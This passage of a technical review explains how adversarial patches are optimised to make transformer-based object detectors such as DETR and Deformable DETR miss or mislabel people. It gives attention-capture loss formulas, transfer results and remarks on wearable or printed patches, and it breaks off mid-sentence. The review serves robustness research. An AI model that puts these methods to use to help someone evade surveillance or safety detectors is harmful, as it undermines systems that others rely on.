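# Physical adversarial patches against vision-transformer object detectors, and how they transfer between detectors

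## Detectors, patches and what transfer means

An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern optimised so that a computer-vision model makes mistakes when the pattern is in view. Printed on a placard or sticker, it can make an object detector (software that finds and labels things in camera images) miss a person, mislabel a vehicle or report something that is not there. The full-image perturbation, an older and better-known attack, spreads a change too faint to notice over every pixel. An attacker can add a full-image perturbation only to the image file, but can print a patch and place it in the scene.

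Most early patches targeted convolutional detectors, but many newer detectors use transformers. An attacker rarely has the exact detector used with a given camera, so a patch optimised on one detector usually has to work on another.

### From image to boxes

For each image, a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and the system drops every box that scores below it. A patch can therefore hide a person just by lowering the score of that person's box below the threshold.

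*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes and attacks YOLOv2, a convolutional detector. For an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, YOLOv2's layers of small learned filters produce a grid 32 times coarser, 20 cells wide and 15 high. Each of the 300 cells holds five predictions, one per preset box shape (an "anchor"). Each prediction has a position, a width and height, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for every class. This gives 1,500 candidate boxes, most with scores near zero. Several candidates usually land on the same object, so a hand-written clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, deletes the near-duplicates.

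Faster R-CNN, the other convolutional detector that appears throughout the patch literature, detects objects in two stages. As *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes it, a region proposal network first gives each anchor box an objectness score and adjusts its coordinates. The second stage then classifies and refines the proposals.

DETR, short for "detection transformer", does without anchors and without the clean-up step. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, introduced it, and the same 640 by 480 image takes this route through it:

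1. A convolutional backbone (a ResNet-50 in the basic model) turns the image into a feature grid, again 20 by 15, with 2,048 numbers per cell.
2. A further layer compresses each cell to 256 numbers, and the model lays the cells out as a sequence of 300 vectors. Each vector is a token and stands for one region of the image. The model adds a positional encoding, because without one the transformer has no record of where a token came from.
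3. A transformer encoder of six layers updates every token with information from all the others.
4. A decoder, also of six layers, starts from 100 object queries. These are learned vectors, the same for every image, and each can become one detected object. In the decoder they exchange information with one another and draw on the encoder's tokens.
5. A small network converts each of the 100 results into a box and a class, or into "no object".

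During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one of DETR's 100 predictions, and the loss pushes the unpaired ones towards "no object". Because this penalises duplicates, the model doesn't need a separate step to remove them afterwards. An attacker who wants to hide an object from DETR has to change the prediction that would have detected it to "no object" or another class.

### Attention

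The exchange of information in the encoder and decoder runs on attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation. Learned matrices derive three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. Dividing it by the square root of the vectors' length d gives the attention logit. The softmax function then turns a token's logits into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, and the token's new content is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

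Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so modest differences between them become large differences between weights. For example, if a token's logits towards three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the DETR encoder, the table of weights has 300 rows and 300 columns. Each layer has eight heads that compute such tables in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

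In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. The encoder uses only self-attention. The decoder also uses cross-attention, where the queries come from the object queries and the keys and values come from the encoder's output.

One layer of self-attention connects every region of the image with every other, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so a convolutional network needs a stack of layers to connect distant regions. DETR benefits from these long-range connections. When Carion and colleagues removed its encoder, average precision (the standard accuracy score, defined below) fell by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 points on large objects. Compared with a Faster R-CNN of about the same size and the same overall score, DETR did better on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and worse on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). A patch can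 also use long-range connections to influence distant regions, and dot-product attention has a particular weakness to this.

### Two meanings of "transformer detector", and two of "DINO"

DETR gets its image features from a convolutional network. Some other detectors use a vision transformer (ViT), which processes the image directly. The survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021) distinguishes three designs: a transformer backbone with a conventional detection head, a convolutional backbone followed by a transformer, and a detector that is a transformer throughout. The backbone matters most for patches because it receives the pixels. "ViT-based detector" therefore refers here to any detector whose features come from a vision transformer. "Detection transformer" refers to any member of the DETR family, whatever its backbone.

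YOLOS is the plainest ViT-based detector. Its name comes from *You Only Look at One Sequence* (Fang, Liao and colleagues, 2021), and it is unrelated to the YOLO series. The model cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and maps each square to a token with a single linear projection, so the 640 by 480 image yields 1,200 tokens. It then appends 100 learned detection tokens, which serve the same purpose as DETR's object queries, and runs the whole sequence through an encoder, with no decoder. A printed pattern that covers a few squares enters the YOLOS encoder as a few tokens, whereas in DETR it first passes through about fifty convolutional layers. The effect of a patch optimised on DETR may depend partly on that ResNet, and that part of the effect may not transfer to a detector without one.

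The two categories overlap in DINO (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a detection transformer built with either a ResNet-50 backbone or Swin-L, a vision transformer with a hierarchy of resolutions. DINO is a detection transformer with either backbone, but it is a ViT-based detector only with Swin-L, so a robustness figure for "DINO" means little unless the backbone is given. DINO also uses deformable attention, which *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) restricts to a few sampling points around a reference point.

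"DINO" is also the name of a method for pre-training vision transformers without labels, which Fang and colleagues used to pre-train one of their YOLOS models. In the literature on attacks against detectors, "DINO" nearly always means the detector.

### The patch as an optimisation problem

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced adversarial patches with a sticker that made an image classifier label a table with a banana on it as a toaster, at 99% confidence (physical, white-box, classification). Two years later, Thys and colleagues made a patch of about 40 by 40 cm that hid the person holding it from YOLOv2. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had concentrated on stop signs, which vary far less in appearance than people do.

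In both cases the weights of the model stay fixed and the pixels of the patch are the thing that changes. In general form, the attacker looks for

p* = arg maxₚ E[ L( f( A(p, x, l, t) ), y ) ]

where x is an image from a training set, l a location in it, and t a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of scale. The function A transforms the patch p and pastes it into the image, f is the model, y the correct output, and L a loss that grows as the model's output gets worse. E is the average over images, locations and transformations. Brown and colleagues used a targeted version, which maximises the log-probability of a class of the attacker's choosing. The pixels may take any displayable colour, since nobody requires the patch to be inconspicuous.

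Averaging over images makes the patch reusable, and averaging over transformations helps it work once printed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) gave the second method, called expectation over transformation, its general form in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They had observed that ordinary adversarial images stop working after a slight rotation or change of light, so they drew new random transformations at every step of the optimisation and followed the average gradient. In simulation, 1,000 images altered this way were classified as the attacker's chosen class in an average of 96.4% of random views. They also photographed two 3D-printed objects 100 times each. A turtle was classified as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, and a baseball as an espresso in 59%. These were white-box attacks on a classifier, and the alteration covered the whole image or object, so the results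 support the method but don't measure how well patches work against detectors. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. A patch can already use any colour, so it would presumably need to cover more area to become more robust.

With a detector, the attacker must also choose which output to attack. Thys and colleagues tried lowering the "person" score, the objectness score, and the product of the two. Lowering the "person" score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch, optimised on the product, came to look like a teddy bear, which is one of the detector's classes. Lowering objectness hid far more people. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks, calls these outcomes misclassification and vanishing, and adds fabrication, where the detector reports an object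 that does not exist.

### What the attacker knows

Following the gradient requires the model's weights. An attack with access to them is white-box, and it shows roughly the worst that a given optimisation method can do to a given detector. An attack without the weights is black-box, and can be query-based or transfer-based. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends many images to the target detector and adjusts the patch according to the scores or labels it returns. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the patch on a surrogate detector, with full access to it, and then tries the finished patch on the target. Transfer matters most for physical patches because someone showing a printed patch to a stranger's camera usually can't query the detector behind it.

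Brown and colleagues already tested transfer by optimising a patch on four classifiers and pasting it into images for a fifth. It worked far better than a picture of a real toaster, but it had to cover much more of the image than a single-image white-box attack needs. The printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. Thys and colleagues report that their patches do not transfer well from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN.

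A transfer test is more demanding when the surrogate and target models differ more. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) uses DETR as the surrogate and five other detectors as targets: Anchor-DETR, DAB-DETR, Conditional DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO. The test is properly black-box because the attacker has no access to the targets, but all five are descendants of DETR. Success is therefore evidence of transfer within one family, and much weaker evidence of transfer to YOLOS or Faster R-CNN.

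The word "transfer" causes some confusion because several authors also say that a patch "transfers" to the physical world, meaning that it still works once printed. A patch can do this without transferring between detectors, and vice versa.

### Scoring an attack

A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The usual minimum is 0.5. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and tends to lower precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

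Papers compute mAP in two ways. COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, averages it over several IoU thresholds, some of them strict, while many patch papers use only the 0.5 threshold and write mAP@0.5. The basic DETR scores 42.0 by COCO's method and 62.4 at the 0.5 threshold, so mAP figures from different papers are not always comparable.

The attack success rate is simpler. For a vanishing attack, it is the share of attacked objects that the detector finds without the patch but misses with it. The two measures can give completely different results. Suppose there are ten photographs, each showing two people, one of whom holds a patch. Without patches, the detector finds all twenty people and makes no false detections, so its AP is 100%.

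| With the patches in place | Person AP | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The ten holders vanish; the ten bystanders remain | 50% | 100% |
| The ten bystanders vanish; the ten holders remain | 50% | 0% |
| All twenty remain, below twenty false "person" boxes with higher scores | 50% | 0% |

In the top two rows, precision is perfect but recall stops at one half. In the bottom row, the detector finds everyone, but half of its boxes are false. For each level of recall, the usual scoring method uses the best precision reached at that level or higher. If a paper reported only the fall from 100% to 50%, readers could not tell whether the patch had hidden anyone who carried it.

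Patches made for detectors can disrupt detection across the image, although Brown and colleagues expected a detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster and leave the rest of the image unaffected. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes an early patch that could be placed anywhere in the image and make the detector miss every object, reducing YOLO's mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) reduced DETR's mAP on COCO to below 3% with a small patch at a fixed position, and their example shows the model failing to detect the other objects in the scene (digital, white-box, detection). These results show severe detector failures, but they don't measure how well a person can hide behind a patch.

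Thys and colleagues come closer to that measurement. They fixed the confidence threshold at 0.4 and counted how many people YOLOv2 still detected in a set of pedestrian photographs. Recall without a patch was 100% by construction, because they used the detector's own output as ground truth. It fell to 87.14% with a patch of random noise and to 26.46% with their best patch. The attack success rate is thus about 74%, but about 13 points of that come from simply covering part of the person. The rate also depends on the threshold. *Localized Query Attack* uses 0.7 in its video tests, so a person with a score of 0.5 counts as hidden there but would count as found at 0.4. Thys and colleagues show video of their printed patch but give no rate for it, so the 26.46% describes only a digital, white-box attack.

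## How a single patch captures attention

Dot-product attention is vulnerable because one token can gain so much influence. Lovisotto and colleagues found that a patch can draw most of the attention in a layer to the single token it covers, and they named this attack Attention-Fool.

### One key and many queries

Take a layer with 100 tokens, and suppose that one token's query matches all 100 keys equally well. The logits are equal, so each key gets a weight of 0.01. If a patch then raises the logit of one key by Δ and leaves the others unchanged, softmax gives that key a weight of

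e^Δ / (e^Δ + 99)

A rise of 4.6 gives the key about 0.50 of the attention, a rise of 7 gives it 0.92, and a rise of 9.2 gives it 0.99. At 0.99, the attention output consists almost entirely of the patched region's value. The layer adds this output to the token's old content, so the token keeps that content but gains almost no information about the rest of the scene.

Having more tokens gives little protection, because the rise in attention score that a patch token needs to take half of the attention is the natural logarithm of the number of other tokens. This rise is 4.6 for 100 other tokens and only 7.8 for 2,500.

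To disrupt the whole layer, the same key has to match the queries of nearly all tokens. Lovisotto and colleagues plotted queries and keys from trained models and found that the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from any given key, so moving the key in that direction raises its dot product with all of them. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key towards some queries would move it away from others.

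### What makes capture easy

To find out when a small change is enough, the same researchers built an artificial attention layer. Its input tokens were random vectors of d numbers, each with mean μ and variance 1. The query projection multiplied each number by −w, and the key projection multiplied it by w. The attacker could change each number in the first token by at most ε and could not change the other tokens. The attack counted as successful if at least 95% of the queries gave the first key a weight of 0.99 or more.

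Three things reduced the ε that the attacker needed: larger projection weights (w), a higher dimension (d), and inputs centred further from zero (μ). The arithmetic of the set-up shows why. If the attacker lowers every number in the first token by ε, the logit of its key rises, on average over the queries, by

w² · μ · ε · √d

When μ is zero, the queries point in all directions, so the average rise is zero. Increasing μ moves the query and key clusters apart.

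Trained transformers largely meet these conditions. Their designers choose a fairly high dimension, and the normalisation step before attention usually includes a learned offset, so its output isn't centred on zero. Training also enlarges the projections. The query and key matrices affect the logits through their product, and the largest singular value of that product is the most it can stretch a vector. Lovisotto and colleagues measured this value in DETR's encoder and in the first six layers of two image classifiers, ViT-B (the base size of the original vision transformer) and DeiT-B (the same design with a different training recipe).

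| Encoder layer | ViT-B / DeiT-B, untrained | ViT-B, trained | DeiT-B, trained | DETR, untrained | DETR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 | 1.27 | 7.93 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 | 1.29 | 10.61 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 | 1.25 | 15.35 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 | 1.27 | 45.26 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 | 1.28 | 49.82 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 | 1.26 | 29.30 |

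A large singular value is only an analogue of a large w, because a real projection stretches some directions far more than others. The table makes capture plausible in trained models but doesn't predict which model will fail. DeiT-B has much larger values than ViT-B, yet it withstood the attack better in the tests described below.

### Why ordinary attacks make little use of it

The standard way to optimise a patch is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to displayable colours. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model's probability for the correct answer falls.

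A change in the tokens X can reach the output of an attention head by two routes. The output is A(X)XW, where A(X) is the table of attention weights and W the value projection. By the product rule, in the notation of Lovisotto and colleagues, its gradient is

[ (∇A(X)) X + A(X) 1 ] W

where 1 stands for a matrix of ones. The term with ∇A(X) describes how the output changes because the attention weights shift. The other term describes how it changes because the values shift while the weights stay fixed. In the first six layers of the ViT and DeiT models, the median ratio of the attention term to the value term was between about 0.03 and 0.07. The gradient through the attention weights was thus typically some 20 times smaller. DETR's inner layers were similar, but the ratio rose to 0.19 in its first layer and 0.11 in its last. It also rose in the last layers of the 12-layer classifiers, to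 as much as 0.47, though a gradient on its way back to the pixels still has to pass through all the earlier layers.

Softmax causes the gap because an attention weight a changes with its own logit at the rate a(1 − a), which is close to zero whenever a is close to 0 or 1. In the example with 100 tokens, raising one logit by 0.1 moves its weight only from 0.010 to 0.011. Raising it by 9.2 would capture the attention, but the gradient at the starting point is almost zero. PGD therefore works mainly by changing the content of the patched token, with the attention weights nearly constant.

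A transformer may withstand such an attack because the attack never reached its weak point. Lovisotto and colleagues think earlier studies overestimated the robustness of vision transformers for this reason.

### Attacking the logits instead of the weights

Attention-Fool avoids the flat slope with a loss on the logits, before softmax. For one head in one layer, it is

L = (1/n) Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ

where n is the number of tokens, i the token under the patch, and Bⱼᵢ the logit between query j and key i. Raising L raises the average match between all queries and the patched key. The attacker combines the heads and layers with a smooth maximum (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials), which concentrates the optimisation on the heads that respond most. Usually the attacker also keeps the cross-entropy term.

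Before computing the logits for this loss, Lovisotto and colleagues rescale the queries and keys so that their average length is 1 in every head. In digital, white-box attacks on image classification, ViT-B still classified 81.6% of the attacked images correctly without the rescaling, but only 0.1% with it.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, developed a similar attack at about the same time, but computed their loss after softmax, by summing the attention weights from all tokens to the patched one. They placed the patch on the token that received the most attention in the model's fifth layer when it processed the clean image. In digital, white-box tests on image classification, one patch optimized with cross-entropy alone reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 22.12%. Adding the attention loss weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 63.46%. The attention loss helped only after they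 corrected for conflicts between the two gradients, when accuracy fell to 18.95%.

Lovisotto and colleagues compared their loss with the Patch-Fool loss, using PGD with momentum for both and fixing the patch in the top left corner. ViT-B kept 17.5% accuracy under the Patch-Fool loss and 0.1% under theirs; DeiT-B kept 52.9% and 13.1%. The comparison covers only the losses, since it leaves out Patch-Fool's choice of position and its original optimiser.

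Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence on the softmax problem in *Corrupting Attention*. They attacked DETR with a full-image perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel, aiming to make the attention of tokens on detected objects uniform. DETR's mAP on COCO fell from 42.1 to 0.97 when they applied this objective to the attention logits, before the softmax, and to 7.96 when they applied it to the attention weights, after the softmax. Another objective, reversing the order of each token's logits, gave scores of 1.28 and 7.45. Random noise of the same size left DETR at 39.9 (digital, white-box, detection). These results support the argument about gradients, but they don't show whether a patch can capture a layer, because the attack scrambles attention instead of capturing it.

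Both attacks on DETR work against dense attention, in which every query attends to every key. With deformable attention, one key can't capture all the queries.

### The test on DETR

For the detection test, Lovisotto and colleagues took 100 images from the COCO validation set and scaled each to at least 800 pixels on its shorter side. They centred a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner and optimised it for 1,000 steps with "no object" as the target answer. They applied the attention loss only to the first encoder layer, where they suspected that large outputs from the convolutional backbone would make the transformer brittle.

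The table gives mAP, computed by COCO's method, for four DETR models in digital, white-box tests of object detection. R50 and R101 have backbones of about 50 and 101 layers. The DC5 versions double the resolution of the backbone's output, so the encoder receives at least 2,500 tokens instead of at least 625.

| Model | Clean | Ordinary loss | Ordinary plus attention loss | Attention loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
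| R50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| DC5-R50 | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
| R101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| DC5-R101 | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

The attention loss strengthened the attack on every model, but by very different amounts. Only R101's score fell below 3, while the basic R50 kept about two fifths of its clean score. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that models with the larger backbone are more vulnerable to their attack. They tested only two backbones on 100 images, which is weak evidence for a general trend. Under the ordinary loss, the most vulnerable model was DC5-R50, which has the smaller backbone.

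The attention loss alone does not use the detector's predictions, yet at this patch size it lowered the score more than the ordinary loss did on all four models. It was less reliable with smaller patches. At 48 by 48 pixels it was no better than the ordinary loss on R50 (42.19 against 42.08) and worse on DC5-R50 (32.60 against 27.69). The combined loss still gave the lowest score on every model at that size, from 34.88 on R50 down to 9.80 on R101.

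The researchers ignored any box that had more than half of its area under the patch, so the drop in scores can't come from objects that the patch simply covered. The clean scores are well above the 42.0 that the basic DETR reaches on the full validation set, which suggests that the sample was easier. The scores are therefore best compared with one another, not with mAP figures from other papers.

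Lovisotto and colleagues also tested whether the captured key caused the failures. DETR's backbone spreads a patch's influence over several neighbouring tokens, so the damage might have come from any of them. The researchers ran the attacked image through R101 but replaced the targeted key with the key from the clean image. This raised the mAP from 2.07 to 48.85, so a single key out of hundreds accounted for nearly all of the damage done by the Attention-Fool patch. With a patch made using the ordinary loss, the same replacement raised the mAP only from 31.76 to 33.35, which shows that the ordinary patch worked by other means.

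### Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

When Attention-Fool appeared, many researchers believed that vision transformers resisted attacks better than convolutional networks. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, reported this for perturbations covering the whole image, using 1,000 photographs from the standard classification benchmark, ImageNet. *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* attributes the advantage to transformers' greater reliance on low-frequency features, meaning broad shapes and gradual changes rather than fine texture. Other studies found no advantage, and *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) describes the literature as split.

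Differences in training explain part of the disagreement. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out that earlier studies had compared large transformers with small convolutional networks and used different training recipes for each. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size and accuracy. Both scored zero against a perturbation of 4/255 per pixel. After adversarial training (training on attacked images), and with the transformer's activation function in the ResNet, the two were practically equal, with ResNet-50 classifying 35.51% of images correctly and DeiT-S 35.50%.

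Bai and colleagues also tested an attack that pasted four patches from a library of textures into the image, covering up to 10% of it. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 19.7%, but their training differed. DeiT-S had trained on heavily altered images, including some made by pasting a piece of one photograph into another, and ResNet-50 had not. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when its training included two of the same alterations.

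DeiT-small, a vision transformer, was easier to fool than the convolutional network ResNet50 when the attacker optimised every pixel of a patch. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin trained both classifiers with the same recipe and ran digital, white-box attacks on images that both classified correctly. One patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the size of a single token, fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. With two patches, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%. Natural corruptions such as noise or blur had the opposite result, fooling DeiT-small on 7.4% of images and ResNet50 on 18.2% when applied to 96 of the 196 token-sized squares.

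Attention appears to explain both results. In Gu and colleagues' visualisations, the transformer gave little attention to naturally corrupted squares and much more to adversarial ones. Their attack used only the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but ran for 10,000 steps. So ordinary gradients can shift attention towards a patch after all, if the attacker runs the optimisation for long enough.

Fu and colleagues varied how much each pixel could change and how widely the changed pixels were spread, to find the point at which the models' ranking reverses. The table shows the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly under digital, white-box attacks.

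| Perturbation | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, each pixel changed by at most 8/255 | 66.83 | 51.16 |
| One patch, each pixel changed by at most 128/255 | 14.50 | 24.64 |
| One patch, no limit on the change | 6.25 | 24.00 |
| 0.5% of pixels, all within one patch | 7.89 | 24.00 |
| 0.5% of pixels, anywhere in the image | 3.57 | 0.16 |

The transformer did better when the change was faint or scattered, and worse when it was strong and concentrated in one place. This difference explains much of the apparent contradiction in the literature. A printed patch is strong and concentrated, so a transformer's robustness to full-image perturbations is little evidence that it will resist a patch. Model size matters too, as the largest pair in the same study, DeiT-B and ResNet-152, had nearly equal results against one unrestricted patch, at 22.12% and 22.64%. These were also published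 models with different training recipes, so the matched comparison by Gu and colleagues is better evidence that the architecture itself matters.

Lovisotto and colleagues ran their own comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images, placing one 16-by-16-pixel patch exactly over the token in the top left corner. The patch covered 0.5% of the image, or 0.17% for the two models marked 384, which take larger images. Momentum means each step follows a running average of recent gradients. The attention loss in the last column is a variant that targets the class token, an extra token these models use to produce their answer.

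| Model | Clean | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, momentum | Attention loss added, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

Every transformer did worse than ResNet50 once the attack used momentum, even without the attention loss. For DeiT-T, momentum alone cut accuracy from 19.8% to 1.5%. Weak optimisation, as well as the neglect of attention, probably contributed to the earlier overestimates of robustness. The attention loss made the most difference on ViT-B-384 and hardly any on DeiT-B-384.

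The ranking also depends on where the patch is. With the patch in the centre of the image, ResNet50 fell to 31.1%, below DeiT-B-384, which kept at least 42%. The transformers' scores changed much less with position.

All of these comparisons involve classifiers. The DETR test didn't include a convolutional detector such as Faster R-CNN, so it can't show that DETR is more vulnerable than those detectors. It does show that a small patch away from the objects can disable a detector with dense attention.

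### How far the results reach

Attention-Fool assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights and intermediate outputs and pastes the patch into the image file at a position fixed in advance. Lovisotto and colleagues did not print the patches or test whether they transfer to other detectors. The loss requires knowing which token the patch falls on, and someone carrying a patch past a camera has little control over which token that is.

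The published objective also maximises the loss for one image, without averaging over other images, positions or viewing conditions as the objectives behind the early printed patches did. The DETR scores therefore come from patches optimised separately for each photograph. A printed patch has to work in every frame without further changes, which may be much harder at such a small size. Gu and colleagues chose an image-specific, white-box attack for their own study because universal and black-box patches achieve only very low fooling rates when they cover a single token.

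The weakness is also harder to exploit without gradients. When Lovisotto and colleagues used Patch-RS, a black-box attack that finds its patch by random search, ViT-B still classified 49.8% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% under the full white-box attack. The attention loss also helped less when the attacker wanted a classifier to predict a specific wrong class, raising the success rate on ViT-B only from 42.7% to 43.6%. This suggests that drawing attention away from the image is easier than controlling which class the model predicts.

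## Deformable attention, decoder queries and attacks on them

Attention-Fool doesn't work on DINO and many other newer detectors, because each query in their deformable attention attends to only a few points and no single key is shared by all queries. In response, researchers have developed attacks that use a pair of patches working together, a patch that focuses on the object and the decoder, or faint perturbations of the whole image.

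### Reading a few points instead of every token

Zhu and colleagues designed deformable attention to reduce the computation needed to train and run DETR. DETR needs 500 passes through the COCO training images, 10 to 20 times as many as Faster R-CNN. An untrained dense layer spreads its attention almost evenly over all tokens and takes a long time to learn where to concentrate it. The number of attention weights also grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the fine feature grids that help with small objects require too much computation.

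In deformable attention, every query has a reference point p, a position in the image. In the encoder, this is the query's own position. A linear projection of the query's content z produces K offsets from the reference point and K scores, which softmax turns into attention weights. The layer reads the features at the K points and averages them under these weights. The output for one query is

DeformAttn(z, p, x) = Σₘ Wₘ [ Σₖ Aₘₖ W′ₘ x(p + Δpₘₖ) ]

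where m numbers the heads and k the sampling points, Δpₘₖ is an offset, Aₘₖ the attention weight of that point, and x(·) the feature vector at a position. Wₘ and W′ₘ are learned projections. In each head, the weights sum to one. The points usually fall between grid cells, so the layer interpolates between the nearest ones.

Deformable DETR reads from four feature grids of different resolutions. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, the grids have 80 by 60, 40 by 30, 20 by 15 and 10 by 8 cells, for a total of 6,380 tokens. With K = 4 points per grid, each head reads 16 points per query, whereas a head with dense attention would compute 6,380 weights.

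Deformable attention computes its sampling offsets and attention weights only from the query's content, without a dot product between queries and keys. If one of a query's sampling points lands on the patch, the patch changes the features sampled there. To change where the query samples, the patch must first alter the query, either through the convolutional backbone, which mixes each region with its surroundings, or through earlier attention layers. Both effects probably weaken with distance.

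The offsets have no maximum length, however. A query whose content changes in the right way can read from anywhere in the image.

### Two patches that work together

Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, exploited the unlimited offsets. In their collaborative attack, a source patch steers the sampling points of as many queries as possible to a chosen spot, and a destination patch at that spot carries the pattern that disrupts detection. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, had described the method in an earlier version of the study. The source patch minimises the sum of two losses,

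L_in = mean of |p + Δp − T|²

L_att = −(mean of a)

where T is the position of the destination patch and a the attention score of a sampling point before softmax. The means run over all queries, heads, layers and sampling points. The destination patch maximises the detector's ordinary training loss.

L_in probably accounts for most of the attack's effect. Raising all of a query's scores by the same amount leaves its attention weights unchanged, and once all its sampling points are at the destination, the weights make little difference.

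The researchers also tried three attacks that need no second patch. The inward attack pulls the points to a spot where nothing is placed, and the outward attack pushes them away from it. Neither uses the detector's ordinary loss. The third, a standalone patch, both draws the points to itself and raises the ordinary loss. For comparison, the researchers ran an older attention attack, based mainly on Attention-Fool with elements of Patch-Fool.

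*Adversarial Attention Deficit* optimised the patches on 360 COCO images and measured average precision on 40 others. The table gives the Deformable DETR results from its supplement, multiplied by 100. The attacks are digital and white-box, and the task is detection.

| Attack | Patches spread evenly | Patches placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Older attention attack | 40.5 | 49.0 |
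| Inward | 5.5 | 22.1 |
| Outward | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Standalone | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Collaborative | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The older attack had little effect, as expected from the formula for deformable attention. The outward attack did more damage than the inward one, so detection can fail when queries read from the wrong places, even if they don't converge on the patch. Spacing the patches evenly helped every attack, which fits the idea that a patch mainly influences the queries near it.

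On a single image, a pair of patches achieves little more than a standalone patch. The second patch made much more difference on MVDeTr, a detector that combines the views of seven cameras and lets queries in one view read from the others. With patches in three of the seven views, multi-object detection accuracy (MODA) was between 0.66 and 0.84 for a standalone patch, depending on its size, and between 0.27 and 0.46 for a pair. Under the older attention attack, it was 0.88 at every size. The pair also worked when the source and destination patches were in different views. With sources in three cameras and destinations in the other four, MODA was 0.375.

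The older attack may have failed partly because this comparison gave it a harder task. Lovisotto and colleagues had optimised a separate patch for each photograph, while the patches here had to work on images outside the training set. A test on the original DETR under the same conditions would have shown how much this mattered, but Alam and colleagues used only detectors with deformable attention in their 2023 version. That version also has no patch made with the ordinary loss alone, so it doesn't show how much of the standalone patch's success comes from steering the sampling points.

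All of these tests are digital. The researchers suggest that someone could wear a standalone patch on a T-shirt, and that the collaborative attack would also need something stationary, such as a patterned bag or tent. They found that one source pattern could be used at several positions in the image without weakening the attack, with AP at 0.2 or lower for a shared pattern and 0.4 for separate ones. But the losses steer the sampling points to fixed image coordinates, so the destination would have to stay in the same place in the camera's view. The attacker also needs the detector's weights.

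### Attacking the object and the decoder

Wang, Li and colleagues designed the Localized Query Attack (LQA) to transfer from DETR to other detectors (*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*). They argue that a single patch can't easily attract both object and background tokens, because the two kinds of token have such different features. Newer encoders also tend to concentrate on the regions around objects, so a patch trained to attract attention from the whole image may not suit these encoders.

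LQA therefore considers only the tokens inside the box of a detected object. Its encoder loss is

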